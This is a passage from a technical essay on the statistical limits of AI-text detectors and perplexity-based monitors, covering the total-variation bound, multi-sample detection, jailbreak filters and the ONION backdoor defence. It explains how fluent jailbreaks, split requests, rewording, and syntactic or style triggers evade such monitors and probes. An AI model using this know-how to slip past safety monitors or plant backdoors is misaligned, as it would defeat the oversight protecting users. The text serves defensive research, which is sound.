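A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. The probability that a machine text falls in that set is the detection rate (TPR), and the probability that a human text does is the false-positive rate (FPR). By the definition above, the two can't differ by more than TV, so

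$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \min(\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV},\; 1)$$

AUROC equals the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the highest curve that this inequality allows gives the limit:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875, and at 0.2 the limit is 0.68. A detector that may flag only 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of machine texts at a distance of 0.5 and 21% at 0.2. Catching 90% under the same limit requires a distance of at least 0.89.

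The theorem doesn't determine how large the distance is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, because a better model imitates human text more closely, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate the distance exactly. The output of larger networks was closer to the source. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human text from the web. Real texts vary too much for a direct calculation, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. The estimated distance again fell as the models grew. But reducing the vocabulary to five labels discards most of what could distinguish the texts, so the true distance was probably much larger than the estimates and may not have followed the same trend.

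A more capable model does not necessarily imitate human writing better. GPT-2 only learned to continue text, whereas chat training gives a model the assistant style that commercial detectors recognise.

Published results give a rough lower bound on the distance, because a detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate can't exceed it. Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents with a false-positive rate of 0.00%. If that sample was representative, the distance for those texts was at least about 0.97, and the theorem ruled out very little. A low detection rate, however, doesn't show that the distance is small. When Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts from models fine-tuned on novelists' books, the human and machine distributions may have been close, or Pangram may have missed a difference that another detector could find.

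Developers can also increase the distance deliberately by watermarking a model's output, though paraphrasing can undo part of the effect.

### More samples from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but consider it too pessimistic for a detector that has several samples from one source. Their example is a social media account with many posts, all of them written either by a person or by a program. If the $n$ samples are independent, the distance between the combined distributions is

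$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

where $I$, the Chernoff information, is a measure of how different the two distributions are, and $o(n)$ stands for terms that matter less and less as $n$ grows. Unless the distributions are identical, $I$ is positive and the distance approaches 1.

A higher limit alone doesn't mean that any detector does better. But the best possible test checks whether the samples are more probable under $M$ or under $H$, and its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to exactly $1 - \mathrm{TV}_n$, so both rates fall towards zero as samples accumulate.

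Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed for an AUROC of $A$ on the order of

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-A}$$

Halving the total variation (TV) distance between the human and machine distributions quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart. If the scores of human and machine samples follow bell curves of equal width, reaching an AUROC of 0.96 takes about 25 samples at a distance of 0.2 and about 100 at 0.1. This quadratic growth is close to the worst case. If the machine occasionally produced something no person would write, one such sample would be enough to identify it, and the number needed would grow only in proportion to 1/TV.

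The samples can also be sentences from a single text, but these are rarely independent because sentences on the same topic resemble one another. A second version of the result covers this case, in which the detector needs more samples as the dependence gets stronger. Both versions assume the best possible test, which requires knowing the exact probability of every text under both distributions. Nobody knows these probabilities, so a real detector needs more samples and may never reach the same accuracy.

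The paper's experiments support the general direction. The AUROC of public detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages became longer. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs from the same source, which looks too good. Under the bell-curve assumption, a second independent passage should raise it only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed, perhaps passages that appeared in both training and test pairs. The generators, from GPT-2 to Llama-2, are long out of date, but Rivera Soto and colleagues found the same effect on newer models when they tested pooled documents.

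Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) add in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* that machine text contains many stretches a person might have written word for word, such as "Thank you for your letter". They looked for identical sentences in human and machine texts from four datasets and found some in each dataset, though usually few. If a share $\alpha$ of a machine text's sentences is human-like and the sentences are independent, the number of sentences a detector needs grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, so it needs four times as many when half are human-like.

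Mixing in human-like sentences lowers the average distance per sentence from TV to $(1-\alpha)$TV, and the formula from Chakraborty and colleagues then gives the same factor, so this is not an entirely new obstacle. The remedy is more useful. It removes the most human-like stretches before scoring the rest, much as Guo and colleagues score only the least probable tokens.

### Why the limit doesn't rule out jailbreak detection

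The theorem holds for any two distributions, so $M$ could also be harmful prompts and $H$ harmless ones. But the argument that the distance shrinks doesn't apply to prompts. Machine and human text could in principle become identical, because text that imitates human writing perfectly can still come from a machine. A prompt that imitates harmless prompts perfectly is itself harmless. If a prompt's text determines whether it is harmful, no prompt belongs to both groups, so the distance is 1 and the theorem allows an AUROC of 1.

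Fluent jailbreaks reduce a different distance, the one between the perplexity distributions of harmful and harmless prompts. This distance can't exceed the distance between the prompts themselves, because calculating a statistic from a text can lose information but never add any. The theorem's bound for a statistic depends on the distance between that statistic's distributions. If the perplexity distributions are only 0.1 apart, no rule that uses perplexity alone can have an AUROC above 0.595, but a monitor that reads the whole prompt may face no limit. With authorship, the distance between human and AI-written texts may itself be small, and then a better detector gains little.

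A distance of 1 means only that a perfect classifier exists in theory. Someone still has to build it and have enough compute to run it. When the text doesn't contain enough information to decide, the distance is below 1 and some errors are unavoidable. This happens, for example, when an attacker splits a request into harmless-looking messages and the classifier sees only one of them. Reading the whole conversation increases the distance, much as extra samples do for authorship.

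### A third monitor that uses perplexity

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. The model works normally until its input contains a certain trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Many early triggers were meaningless words inserted into a sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed to find them by deleting each word in turn and measuring what happens to the perplexity under GPT-2. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

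$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ the perplexity without that word. If the score exceeds a threshold, ONION removes the word and passes the rest of the sentence to the model.

The tests covered five attacks on small models that classified film reviews, tweets and news articles. On average, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and the models' accuracy on normal text by about 1 point. In the published figures, the average drop in success rate was 62 points for inserted words but only 38 for an inserted sentence. Most words in an inserted sentence fit the words around them, so deleting one of them lowers the perplexity only slightly.

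ONION's false alarms are much like those of a jailbreak filter. The normal words it removed were mostly rare ones. In a harmless review, the word "soccer" got a suspicion score of 86.90, and a meaningless trigger in another review got 86.88. In one test on film reviews, only 56% of the words that ONION removed from sentences with triggers were triggers.

These errors do less harm than a false accusation or a blocked prompt, because the rest of the sentence still reaches the model. But they may reduce accuracy more than Qi and colleagues report. In that test, the model classified 90% of normal reviews correctly when ONION removed nothing and 82% when it removed at least one word, though reviews with rare words may already have been harder to classify. The two groups together give an overall accuracy of 87.8%, not the published 89.95%, so accuracy fell by perhaps 3 points rather than 1.

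A trigger can also be a grammatical structure or a style, with no unusual words. In a sentence such as "If it rains, the match moves indoors", deleting almost any word makes the text less fluent, so no word looks suspicious. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Hidden Killer* that ONION had almost no effect on triggers based on sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) likewise explains that a change in perplexity no longer reveals the trigger. The ONION paper lists sentence structure and word substitution as limits of the method.

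The evidence on style is thinner. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes style triggers as strongly resistant to ONION, apparently based on earlier work. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing* (2022) suggests that rewriting a sentence in another style may change its correct label. If so, some apparent successes of style triggers were not caused by a backdoor.

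ONION has the same weakness as the other two uses of perplexity, but a monitor that checks the text's meaning would not necessarily do better. A sentence that begins with "if" has a harmless meaning and is a trigger only because of what one particular model has learned. A monitor would therefore probably have to examine the model, for instance by comparing its answers to several wordings of the same sentence or by inspecting its internal activity.

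### Other surface statistics

All three monitors rely on perplexity, so their results are much weaker evidence about surface statistics in general than about perplexity. Some surface statistics are reliable. For example, the number of zero-width characters in a text is a surface statistic, and a program can count them without error because it looks for the characters themselves.

Statistics that measure a by-product also differ in how easily someone can change them. The evasion methods that Rivera Soto and colleagues compared changed Binoculars' AUROC far more than the style detector's, though the style detector had the advantage of sample texts. Researchers therefore need to measure case by case how reliably a surface statistic indicates authorship, and the result may change when someone builds a better rewriting tool.

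The objection is more general for harmful requests. People can word the same request in many ways, and a surface statistic may change with each wording. A statistic that had the same value for every rewording of a harmful request, and a different value for every harmless request, would in effect classify requests by meaning. A cruder statistic can still catch attackers who don't reword their requests, or whose tools can't.

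An activation probe reads a model's internal activations rather than the surface of the text, but it too may learn a by-product of harm. This could be why the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed far more attacks once a language model had rewritten them as stories.
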